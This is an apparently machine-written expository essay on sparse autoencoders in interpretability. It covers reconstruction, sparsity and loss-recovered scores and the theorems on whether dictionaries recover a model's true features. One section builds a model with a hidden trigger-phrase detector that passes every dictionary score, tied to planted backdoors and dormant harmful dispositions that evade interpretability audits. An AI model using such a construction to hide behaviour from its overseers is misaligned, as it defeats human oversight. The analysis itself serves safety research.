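# What reconstruction and loss scores show about the completeness of sparse dictionaries

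## Sparse dictionaries and three meanings of "complete"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list called a dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary's entries match the concepts the larger model uses, such as a language, a landmark or a bug in a piece of code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a language model with a single layer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. By October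 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies from language processing alone.

Researchers usually publish a dictionary with a few scores that measure how closely its sums match the original states and how well the larger model performs when the sums replace those states. Whether the dictionary is missing anything is a separate question, and people who call a dictionary "complete" can mean several things.

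### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one point in the network is called an activation, written here as $x$, with $n$ entries. Researchers often take $x$ from the residual stream, the running sum that connects the layers. Each layer computes an output from the current sum and adds it to that sum, so an early layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

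Reading such a vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails in language models. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A better guess is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single coordinate. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum

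$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j ,$$

where each $f_j$ is a feature, a direction that the model itself uses to represent something, and the coefficient $a_j$ gives the strength of that feature on the current token. Most coefficients are zero on most tokens, because most text has nothing to do with most concepts. Some of the oldest evidence comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

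It is less clear how well defined the $f_j$ are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit firmly to any. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Talking about "every feature" assumes that there is a definite set to count, and I am not aware of a proof that a real language model has one.

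The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of dimensions $n$, which is called superposition. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

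*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Three unit vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3$ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, then $x = 2w_1$, and the inner products of $x$ with the three directions are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. Setting negative values to zero leaves $(2, 0, 0)$, which recovers the strengths of all three features exactly, even though $x$ has only two dimensions. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and $x$ is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active. Superposition works as long as few features are active together.

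Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. If it does, the width of a layer gives no useful upper bound on the number of features in it, and there is no full list of features to check a dictionary against.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the $f_j$ and $a_j$ from activations alone. It has two parts. The encoder computes a long vector $z$ from the activation, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

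$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j} z_j d_j .$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, as in the example of the three vectors. Each entry $z_j$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder, and the latent fires when $z_j$ is above zero. The vector $d_j$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The dictionary is the set of all the $d_j$. (Many papers call the latents "features", which makes it hard to ask whether a latent matches a feature of the model.)

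Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \,\right].$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Without some sparsity penalty or constraint, the problem has no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can generally express the same $x$ in infinitely many ways. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening every $d_j$ in proportion, so developers either fix the $d_j$ at length one or multiply each $z_j$ in the penalty by the length of its direction.

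Two variants are now common. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token, so they need no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them at large scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The JumpReLU autoencoders of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold below which it stays at zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

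The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for an average over activations, which developers collect at the chosen layer while running the language model on a body of text. The sampled distribution can be very large. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller scale, with 500 million tokens of web text and 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is 32 latents for each of the 2,304 dimensions of the model's residual stream.

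### The usual scores

The plainest score is the mean squared error, the first term of the loss on its own:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Its size depends on the units of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of a very lazy reconstruction, one that returns the average activation for every token. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, and explained variance is what remains:

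$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average activation. Scaling the activations beforehand can affect the figure. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by a single constant, which cancels in the ratio. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length, so tokens with unusually long vectors counted no more than others. Percentages from the two procedures are therefore not strictly comparable.

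Sparsity has its own score, L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \left[\, \#\{\, j : z_j > 0 \,\} \,\right].$$

Templeton and colleagues reported an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65% for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, so the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance. Even in the smallest dictionary, which had about a million latents, a typical token used fewer than 0.03% of them.

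Loss recovered is the share of the model's next-token prediction performance that remains when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. It is zero when $\hat{x}$ performs as badly as a deliberately destructive replacement, such as a vector of zeros. A dead latent is one that never fires over a stated number of test tokens, 10 million in both Templeton and colleagues' work and Gao and colleagues'.

Nobody designed reconstruction and loss scores to test completeness. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they used a mix of manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction loss and toy models with known answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

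### Three claims of completeness

Write $S$ for the set of features that are active on at least one sampled activation, and $F$ for the set of features that the model could activate on any input whatever. Everything in $S$ is also in $F$. Someone who calls a dictionary complete may be making any of these claims:

1. Good reconstruction: on average over the sampled distribution, $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.
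2. Sample completeness: every feature in $S$ has its own latent.
3. Model completeness: every feature in $F$ has its own latent.

For a feature to have its own latent, some $d_j$ must point in nearly the same direction as the feature, and that latent must fire when the feature is active. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words that start with S might fire on 95% of such words but fail to fire on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Checking only the directions would not reveal this problem, but anyone who used the latent to detect words that start with S would miss those cases.

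Good reconstruction does not imply sample completeness. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents that may use only one of them per token. It could store a separate direction for every possible activation, which would give it an ideal L0 of 1 and an ideal FVU of zero. Yet its dictionary would reveal nothing about the features whose sum produced each activation. This case is a warning about the scores rather than a description of practice, since real dictionaries are finite. Still, as Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, recovering a specified structure is a separate endpoint from the reconstruction and sparsity in the training objective. Conversely, a dictionary with all the right directions can still reconstruct imperfectly, because a sparsity penalty on the size of the $z_j$ pulls them below their true values.

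The gap between sample completeness and model completeness comes instead from features that never fire on the sampled text. Suppose a model has a feature that fires only on the phrase "violet ledger at low tide", and the phrase occurs nowhere in the text on which developers train and score the autoencoder. The feature's coefficient is then zero on every sampled activation. It adds nothing to any $x$ in the loss, so giving it a latent would not lower the loss. Even if the autoencoder reconstructed every sampled activation perfectly and had a latent for every feature in $S$, its dictionary would still lack an entry for this feature. A feature that is in $F$ but not in $S$ is called an unseen feature.

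Training on more text reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ strings of five words, about 2.5 billion times the number of tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 dictionary. Most of those strings are nonsense, but a trigger phrase can be nonsense too. However, a new input need not involve a new feature. Templeton and colleagues trained only on text and found that some of their latents also responded to images of the same subjects, so a dictionary can cover much more than the inputs in its sample. How much more has to be measured, and the image results involve only features that the text had already activated.

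Many uses of a dictionary don't require model completeness. Bricken and colleagues list several, including working out what a feature contributes on a particular example, monitoring for a known feature, and editing a feature to change the model's behaviour. Each use needs some good latents, but may still work if the dictionary has gaps elsewhere.

A safety guarantee requires more than sample completeness. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features would guarantee that it will not engage in dangerous behaviour such as deception. Suppose, for example, that someone wants to show that a model has no dormant disposition, meaning a harmful tendency that appears only under some rare trigger. A tendency that the sampled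 text set off would not be dormant, so the claim is about inputs that nobody sampled, which sample completeness does not cover.

Such a disposition might use only features that ordinary text also activates, in which case a sample-complete dictionary would at least contain those features. But this is a further assumption about the model that needs its own evidence. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. One convincing latent is enough to show that a model represents something of this kind, but ruling out any others requires a complete list, and they describe theirs as incomplete.

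## What the formulas can and cannot bound

Explained variance is an average over tokens, so a feature's effect on it depends on how often and how strongly the feature fires, and a rare feature has a tiny effect.

### The weight of one feature

Take an activation $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$ in which every $f_j$ has length one. Suppose that one feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, and that a dictionary reconstructs everything in $x$ except this feature. On tokens where the feature does not fire, the error is zero. On the others, the residual (the activation minus its reconstruction) is $a f_j$, which has squared length $a^2$. The average squared error is

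$$p \cdot a^2 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,a^2 .$$

The decoder's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb the feature's average contribution, which lowers the error to $p(1-p)a^2$, a small reduction when $p$ is small. If the feature's strength varies from token to token, $a^2$ stands for its average squared strength on the tokens where it fires. If other latents reconstruct part of the missing feature, its absence adds even less error.

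FVU divides this error by the total variance of the activations,

$$V = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(a_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)\, f_i^{\top} f_j .$$

The second sum is zero if the features fire independently or if their directions are perpendicular. Neither condition holds exactly in a language model, where a feature for French text and a feature for Paris will often fire together. But if the correlations are weak, leaving out one feature raises FVU by about $p a^2 / V$.

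Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the same weighting for the whole training loss, including the sparsity penalty. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent fires for only one feature. Squared errors then add up by Pythagoras' theorem, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

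where $n_i$ is the number of latents that the autoencoder devotes to feature $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on a token where that feature fires. They acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions.

With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda z_j$ on each latent, a latent that stands for our feature has a best strength of $a - \lambda/2$ and lowers the expected loss by $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets no latent, however common it is. The other features compete for the $N$ available latents, which should go to the $N$ most frequent features if all are equally strong. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

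How much variance the remaining features carry depends on how quickly frequencies fall off. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-1.5}$. Suppose that all features are equally strong and that a dictionary captures the million most common ones perfectly. The rest then carry less than 0.08% of the variance, even if the list of features never ends, because the sum of $i^{-1.5}$ converges. Nobody knows the real distribution, and if it is flatter, the rare features would carry more of the variance and a dictionary without them would score visibly worse.

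### Fifty million missing features

Some round numbers give a sense of scale. Set the total variance to 1 and let 50 features of equal strength be active on each token. Each contributes one fiftieth of the variance, so $a^2 = 0.02$. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens then contributes

$$p\,a^2 = 10^{-9} \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-11},$$

or 2 parts in 100 billion. Dividing 0.001 by this figure gives 50 million. A dictionary could lack about 50 million such features before its FVU rose by 0.001.

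A change of 0.001 is close to the random variation between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five dictionaries on GPT-2 with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. FVU, measured outside the single direction that carries most of GPT-2's variance, averaged 0.139. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.0003, which corresponds to 15 million missing features in the example above.

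Dead-latent counts do no better at this frequency. Even if the dictionary contained a correct latent for one of these features, the latent would have a 99% chance of never firing over the usual 10 million test tokens, in which case the test would classify it as dead.

About 37 million of the 50 million features would also be missing from the training text. The dictionaries released as *GPT2 Small SAEs* have about 25,000 latents each and were trained on 300 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in a billion tokens has a 74% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

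A falling loss also doesn't prove that a larger dictionary is finding new features. Some features may have several dimensions, such as a circle on which the days of the week lie. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc, kept reducing the loss. In a simulation with one common feature of this type and many ordinary ones, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. But this may not happen in practice. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, as the researchers expect of real features, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. The researchers leave open which case describes real dictionaries.

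### What held-out text establishes

Developers can score a dictionary on text held out from training, which guards against a dictionary that has merely memorised its sample. Any method can perfectly reconstruct a small enough sample. A dictionary whose only entry is a single activation reconstructs that activation with zero error but explains nothing about the next token. Real samples are far too large to memorise this way. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, used about 6,800 tokens per latent. But a dictionary trained only on tax forms could still score well by using patterns that occur only in tax forms.

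There is some theory about how far scores on one sample carry over to another. Vainsencher (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, asked whether a new example "from the same source" would have an error of similar size, and proved bounds on the gap. Write $N$ for the number of sampled activations, $n$ for their dimension and $h$ for the number of dictionary entries. In the form that *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (2020) gives, the gap between the average error on the sample and the expected error is at most of order

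$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,h \log N}{N}} .$$

*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (2013) proves a uniform result, which holds for every dictionary in the class at once, so it also covers dictionaries that training has not fully optimised.

These bounds are very loose at the scale of language models. For Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens, the expression comes to about 2.6, ignoring constants. A reconstruction that explains none of the variance has an FVU of 1, so a bound of 2.6 on the gap is uninformative.

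Held-out text gives a much tighter estimate because the dictionary is fixed before scoring. If the squared error has standard deviation $\sigma$ across tokens, its average over $N$ independent tokens is typically within about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ of the true average. For 10 million tokens, that is about $\sigma/3000$. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real precision is lower, but a large test set still measures the average error well.

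However, this measures only the average error on new text from the same distribution. The true average contains the factor $p$, as the sample average does, so even with unlimited held-out text, the 50 million missing features would add only 0.001 to FVU, and a feature that the distribution never activates would add nothing. A random sample can also put an upper bound on how often unseen features fire in total, but only on text drawn in the same way.

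Some software computes the ratio of error to variance for each token and then averages the ratios. This changes how much each token counts, but a feature that fires rarely still affects few of the ratios.

### Two models with identical scores

A construction shows that no score based only on how the model behaves on the sample can guarantee model completeness, however good the score is. Frequency arguments alone do not rule out such a guarantee.

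Let $M$ be a model and $T$ the set of texts on which developers train and score a dictionary $D$. Suppose the best possible case, in which $D$ has a latent for every feature that $M$ could activate on any input. We can build a second model, $M'$, as follows.

1. Choose a phrase that does not occur in $T$, such as "violet ledger at low tide".
2. Add a unit to $M$ before the layer where the autoencoder sits. The unit counts how many of the last five words match the phrase, position by position, subtracts four, and sets negative results to zero. Its output is 1 if all five words match and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, the unit adds $c\,v$ to the activation, where $v$ is a direction far from every decoder direction in $D$ and $c$ is a large number.
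3. Add another unit just after that layer. It changes the model's output only if the activation's component along $v$ exceeds a threshold. Set the threshold higher than any such component that arises when developers score $D$ on $T$, but low enough for $c\,v$ to exceed it.

$M'$ represents the phrase with $v$, so $v$ is one of its features, and $D$ has no latent for $v$. Yet on every text in $T$, both new units output zero, and $M'$ computes exactly what $M$ computes.

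Every score is therefore the same for both models. Mean squared error, explained variance, L0 and the dead-latent count depend only on the sampled activations and the dictionary. Training a new dictionary wouldn't distinguish the models either, since the same activations and random starting weights would produce $D$ again.

Loss recovered also depends on how the later layers process the reconstructions and the destructive baseline. No text in $T$ would produce these vectors by itself, so $M$ and $M'$ might process them differently. The threshold in step 3 prevents this because it is higher than the component along $v$ of every original activation, every reconstruction and the baseline.

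No score can have a value that guarantees model completeness, because whatever value $D$ reaches for $M$, it also reaches for $M'$, where it is incomplete. The same reasoning applies to anything else that people derive from running the model on $T$, including the labels they write after looking at the texts on which each latent fires most strongly.

A real transformer can run step 2 only if its attention layers first bring the five words together at one position, which they can do. The approach also works for triggers far more complex than a phrase. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites a result that a two-layer network with only $2N + d$ parameters can produce any desired labels on $N$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. If the labels are 0 for every sampled input and 1 for one other input, the network is a detector for that other input.

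The argument proves that a model like $M'$ is possible, but not that one is likely. The same reasoning would count against any finite test. For example, a spell-checker that passes on 10,000 words could still fail on the next one. If a phrase appears neither in the sample nor in the model's training text, there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a detector for it.

There are still reasons not to dismiss the possibility. The text developers use for a dictionary usually differs from the model's training text, so a phrase can appear in only one of them. Someone could also plant a trigger deliberately. Training also leaves behaviour outside the sample partly undetermined. Levine points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, because several algorithms may fit the training data equally well. His example is small networks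 that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group, which develop different internal representations from different random starts. This is evidence of ambiguity, but not of hidden triggers.

How much to worry about $M'$ therefore depends on who trained the model, what data they used, and whether anyone had a motive to hide something. Reconstruction scores contain no information about any of these. The two models have different weights, so the argument does not rule out methods that examine the weights directly, or tests on inputs outside $T$.

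### Spanning a direction and having a latent for it

The dictionary can usually express the direction $v$ of an unseen feature, but it has no separate latent for $v$. A dictionary with 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost certainly spans the space, so every vector, including $v$, equals some weighted sum of decoder directions.

Having a latent for a direction $v$ requires much more than spanning it. If the decoder directions were random, a new direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude with any one of them, and about 0.1 with the closest of the 73,728. Writing $v$ as a sum of them would generally take many latents, and the encoder would have to activate the right ones at the right strengths on a kind of input it was not trained on.

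Suppose a dictionary consists of the three vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from Shi and colleagues' example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the model has a fourth feature in the direction $-w_1$. That direction is in the dictionary's span, since $-w_1 = w_2 + w_3$. When the fourth feature fires with strength 2, the inner products of the activation with the three vectors are $-2$, $1$ and $1$. Setting the negative value to zero leaves $(0, 1, 1)$, and the decoder returns $w_2 + w_3 = -w_1$. This reconstruction has the right direction and half the right length, so it removes three quarters of the squared error. But the latents that fired are those of the second and third features, so anyone reading them would wrongly conclude that those two features were active.

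Encoders can also fail on real vectors that lie within the span. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, was much shorter than a normal activation, and the latents that fired on it mostly reflected the encoder's constant term $b_{\text{enc}}$ instead of the vector. Scaling the vector up did not solve the problem. Researchers make steering vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes the default component that ordinary activations have along some latents' directions. These results show that lying in the span is not enough for the latents to identify a vector, but they do not measure how an encoder treats an unseen feature in ordinary use, because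 a steering vector on its own is not an activation.

Even a feature that fires constantly in the sample may lack its own latent while the reconstruction is perfect. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations of the form $x = a v$, with a single feature $v$. Take any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and use the two decoder directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u .$$

When both latents fire with strength $a / (2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. This works for any $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many dictionaries give perfect reconstruction. At 80 degrees, each decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the true feature. Removing one of the two latents then raises the squared error from zero to $8.3\,a^2$, whereas removing both raises it to only $a^2$. If a TopK autoencoder allows at least two active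 latents, its reconstruction loss does not favor a single latent along $v$ over such a pair. A penalty on the size of the $z_j$ does, because the pair at 80 degrees has a total strength of $5.8a$, compared with $a$ for the single latent.

The most extreme case is a full orthonormal basis, a set of $n$ perpendicular directions of length one in an $n$-dimensional space. Latents cannot be negative, so give each basis direction $e_i$ two latents, one for $e_i$ and one for $-e_i$. On any input, the encoder sets their strengths to the positive and negative parts of the coordinate $e_i^{\top} x$, and the decoder adds the coordinates back together:

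$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i^{\top} x)\, e_i = x .$$

The dictionary's FVU is zero and its loss recovered is 100%. No latent is dead as long as every coordinate takes both signs somewhere in the test text. The reconstruction is also perfect on inputs that nobody has sampled, including the trigger phrase in $M'$. But the dictionary identifies no features. Its basis can be the individual coordinates, or neurons, in which case its latents would look like Bricken and colleagues' example of a polysemantic neuron. Rotating the basis gives infinitely many other dictionaries with the same perfect reconstruction.

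Of the usual scores, only L0 shows what is wrong with this dictionary. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, about 2,304 of the dictionary's 4,608 latents would fire on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

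## Theorems on when good reconstruction finds the true features

A limit on the number of active latents rules out dictionaries like the orthonormal basis. If a dictionary may use only a few entries for each activation, far fewer dictionaries fit the data. Under some conditions only one does, and it is called identifiable. Even then, reordering the entries, or doubling an entry's length and halving its coefficients, never changes the reconstruction. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a solution "essentially unique" if every alternative differs from it only in the order and scale of its entries.

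### The classical uniqueness theorem

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) showed that sparse data without noise typically have a unique dictionary, given enough random samples. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended this result to noisy data. Suppose a model has $m$ features and at most $k$ are active on any token. If a dictionary with $m$ entries reconstructs every sampled activation to within a small error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ entries each time, then under the theorem's conditions each entry matches a true feature, up to order and scale, with an error of at most $C\varepsilon$. The constant $C$ depends on the true features and their coefficients.

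One condition is that two different combinations of at most $k$ features never produce the same activation. It fails if $f_3 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, because the activation $f_1 + f_2$ could come from features 1 and 2 together or from feature 3 alone. Almost every set of directions satisfies the condition when the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, but checking it for a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

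The features must also occur in varied combinations. Call the set of features active on a token its support. For each feature, the supports that contain it must have no other feature in common. Two features that always fire together violate this condition. If their strengths are $a$ and $b$, then

$$a f_1 + b f_2 = \tfrac{2a+b}{3}\, g_1 + \tfrac{a+2b}{3}\, g_2, \qquad g_1 = 2f_1 - f_2, \quad g_2 = 2f_2 - f_1 .$$

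The directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ reconstruct every such activation exactly, with positive coefficients and the same number of active latents as $f_1$ and $f_2$, so more text of the same kind would not help distinguish the two dictionaries. But if feature 1 sometimes fires without feature 2, the false dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct those activations, while the true dictionary needs only one.

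Finally, each support needs enough samples with varied strengths. Take three independent features that fire in pairs, so that the supports are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Four activations on each support, or twelve in total, are enough for a proof:

1. The four activations on $\{1,2\}$ lie in the plane of $f_1$ and $f_2$. A dictionary with three entries has only three pairs of entries, so at least two of the four activations must use the same pair.
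2. If those two activations point in different directions, they span the plane, so the pair of entries spans it too. The same argument applies to the other two planes.
3. The pair for $\{1,2\}$ and the pair for $\{1,3\}$ have one entry in common. It lies in both planes, which meet only along $f_1$, so this entry must point along $f_1$.

The number of samples that the theorem requires grows very quickly. With 73,728 features and only two active per token, it is about $2 \times 10^{14}$, or 400,000 times the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used. That many samples are sufficient but may not be necessary. In small simulations, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the number the theorem requires was usually enough.

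The theorem is also hard to apply to a published dictionary. When more than one feature can be active at a time, the guarantee allows extra entries, but only if the dictionary has fewer than twice as many entries as the model has features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has. The theorem also requires a small error on every sampled activation, whereas explained variance is an average.

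### A guarantee for a training algorithm

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified training algorithm does find it for a particular kind of data. They write the sampled activations as a matrix product

$$X = HV,$$

where each row of $V$ is one of $n$ features and each row of $H$ contains the coefficients for one token. The coefficients are never negative, and only a small, fixed number are nonzero on each token. When a feature fires, its average strength must not be tiny. The entries of $V$ are independent random draws from a normal distribution, which makes the features nearly perpendicular in a large space.

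They also restrict how often features fire together. Each feature must fire on well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ of any other feature's occurrences, where $n$ is the number of features. With a million features, that means well below 0.1%. A feature for French text and a feature for Paris would almost certainly break this rule. In simulations with 256 features, the share of features the autoencoder recovered fell sharply as the overlap approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

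The proof starts with enough random latents that, for every feature $v_i$, at least one points slightly towards it. Each training step adds up the sampled activations, giving more weight to those to which the latent responds strongly. A latent that leans towards $v_i$ responds more to activations that contain $v_i$, so the sum turns it further in that direction. After a fixed number of steps, the latent's cosine similarity with $v_i$ is close to 1.

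This argument requires a very wide autoencoder. If three equally strong features are active per token and each latent fires on 1% of tokens, the bound requires about a million latents per feature, whereas the simulations needed no more than three. Chen and colleagues explain that their proof treats latents as independent, but in practice a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the residual, which makes other latents less likely to learn it.

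The theorem also requires every feature to occur almost as often as the most common one. The ratio of their frequencies must be at least one over some power of $\log n$. In Michaud and colleagues' simulation, frequencies fell as $i^{-1.5}$, so the millionth feature was a billion times rarer than the first. A decline of this kind violates the condition for large enough $n$, whatever the power of the logarithm.

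Chen and colleagues tested what happens when half the features are rarer than the rest. The basic algorithm recovered far fewer features once the rare ones occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version that sets a different target firing frequency for each group of latents still found many of the rare features at ratios below 0.1, but the theorem does not cover this version.

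### Correct directions with incorrect activations

A dictionary can contain all the right directions and still represent a token's features with the wrong strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive an exact solution for autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode. They assume that all features fire independently and with the same probability, and that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Under these assumptions, the true features minimise the reconstruction error, but the latents often have the wrong strengths.

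In one example, feature 1 is perpendicular to features 2 and 3, which point in opposite directions. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, and the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.2)$. The three latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, yet feature 3 has disappeared and feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1. In another example, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

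These failures disappear as features become extremely sparse, because a feature that fires alone has no other feature to cancel it. In that limit, the autoencoder recovers every strength exactly, and the solution is unique if the autoencoder has as many latents as there are features.

Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". This goes beyond what their theorem shows, because opposite pairs and polygons are the arrangements in which cancellation is worst. The problem also affects methods other than autoencoders. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation as those in the first example, so no method could tell the two cases apart from that activation alone.

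The positive result from Chen and colleagues does not contradict this, because it assumes nearly perpendicular features. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery guarantees depend on the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error, and that seemingly conflicting bounds often make different assumptions about these.

### Wrong solutions that the objective permits or prefers

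Training can also settle on the wrong directions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse sparse autoencoders together with several related methods. When features are very sparse, they approximate the reconstruction loss by

$$\sum_i M_i\, \lVert f_i - \hat{f}_i \rVert^2, \qquad M_i = \Pr(\text{only feature } i \text{ is active}) \cdot \mathbb{E}[a_i^2 \mid a_i > 0],$$

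where $\hat{f}_i$ is the autoencoder's output when feature $i$ fires alone with strength 1. Each feature therefore counts in proportion to how often it fires alone. The approximation is only useful if the average token has far less than one active feature. At one per token, the bound on its error is as large as the largest squared reconstruction error.

If every $M_i$ is above zero, this loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder reconstructs each feature on its own. With more latents than features, many dictionaries do this. In a synthetic test with four features, Tang and colleagues found a dictionary with almost zero loss whose directions matched none of the four.

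They also show how training can stop too early. The approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. While the set of features each latent responds to stays fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder weights for a fixed decoder and convex in the decoder weights for a fixed encoder. It need not be convex in both together, so training can reach a point where changing the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't lower the loss.

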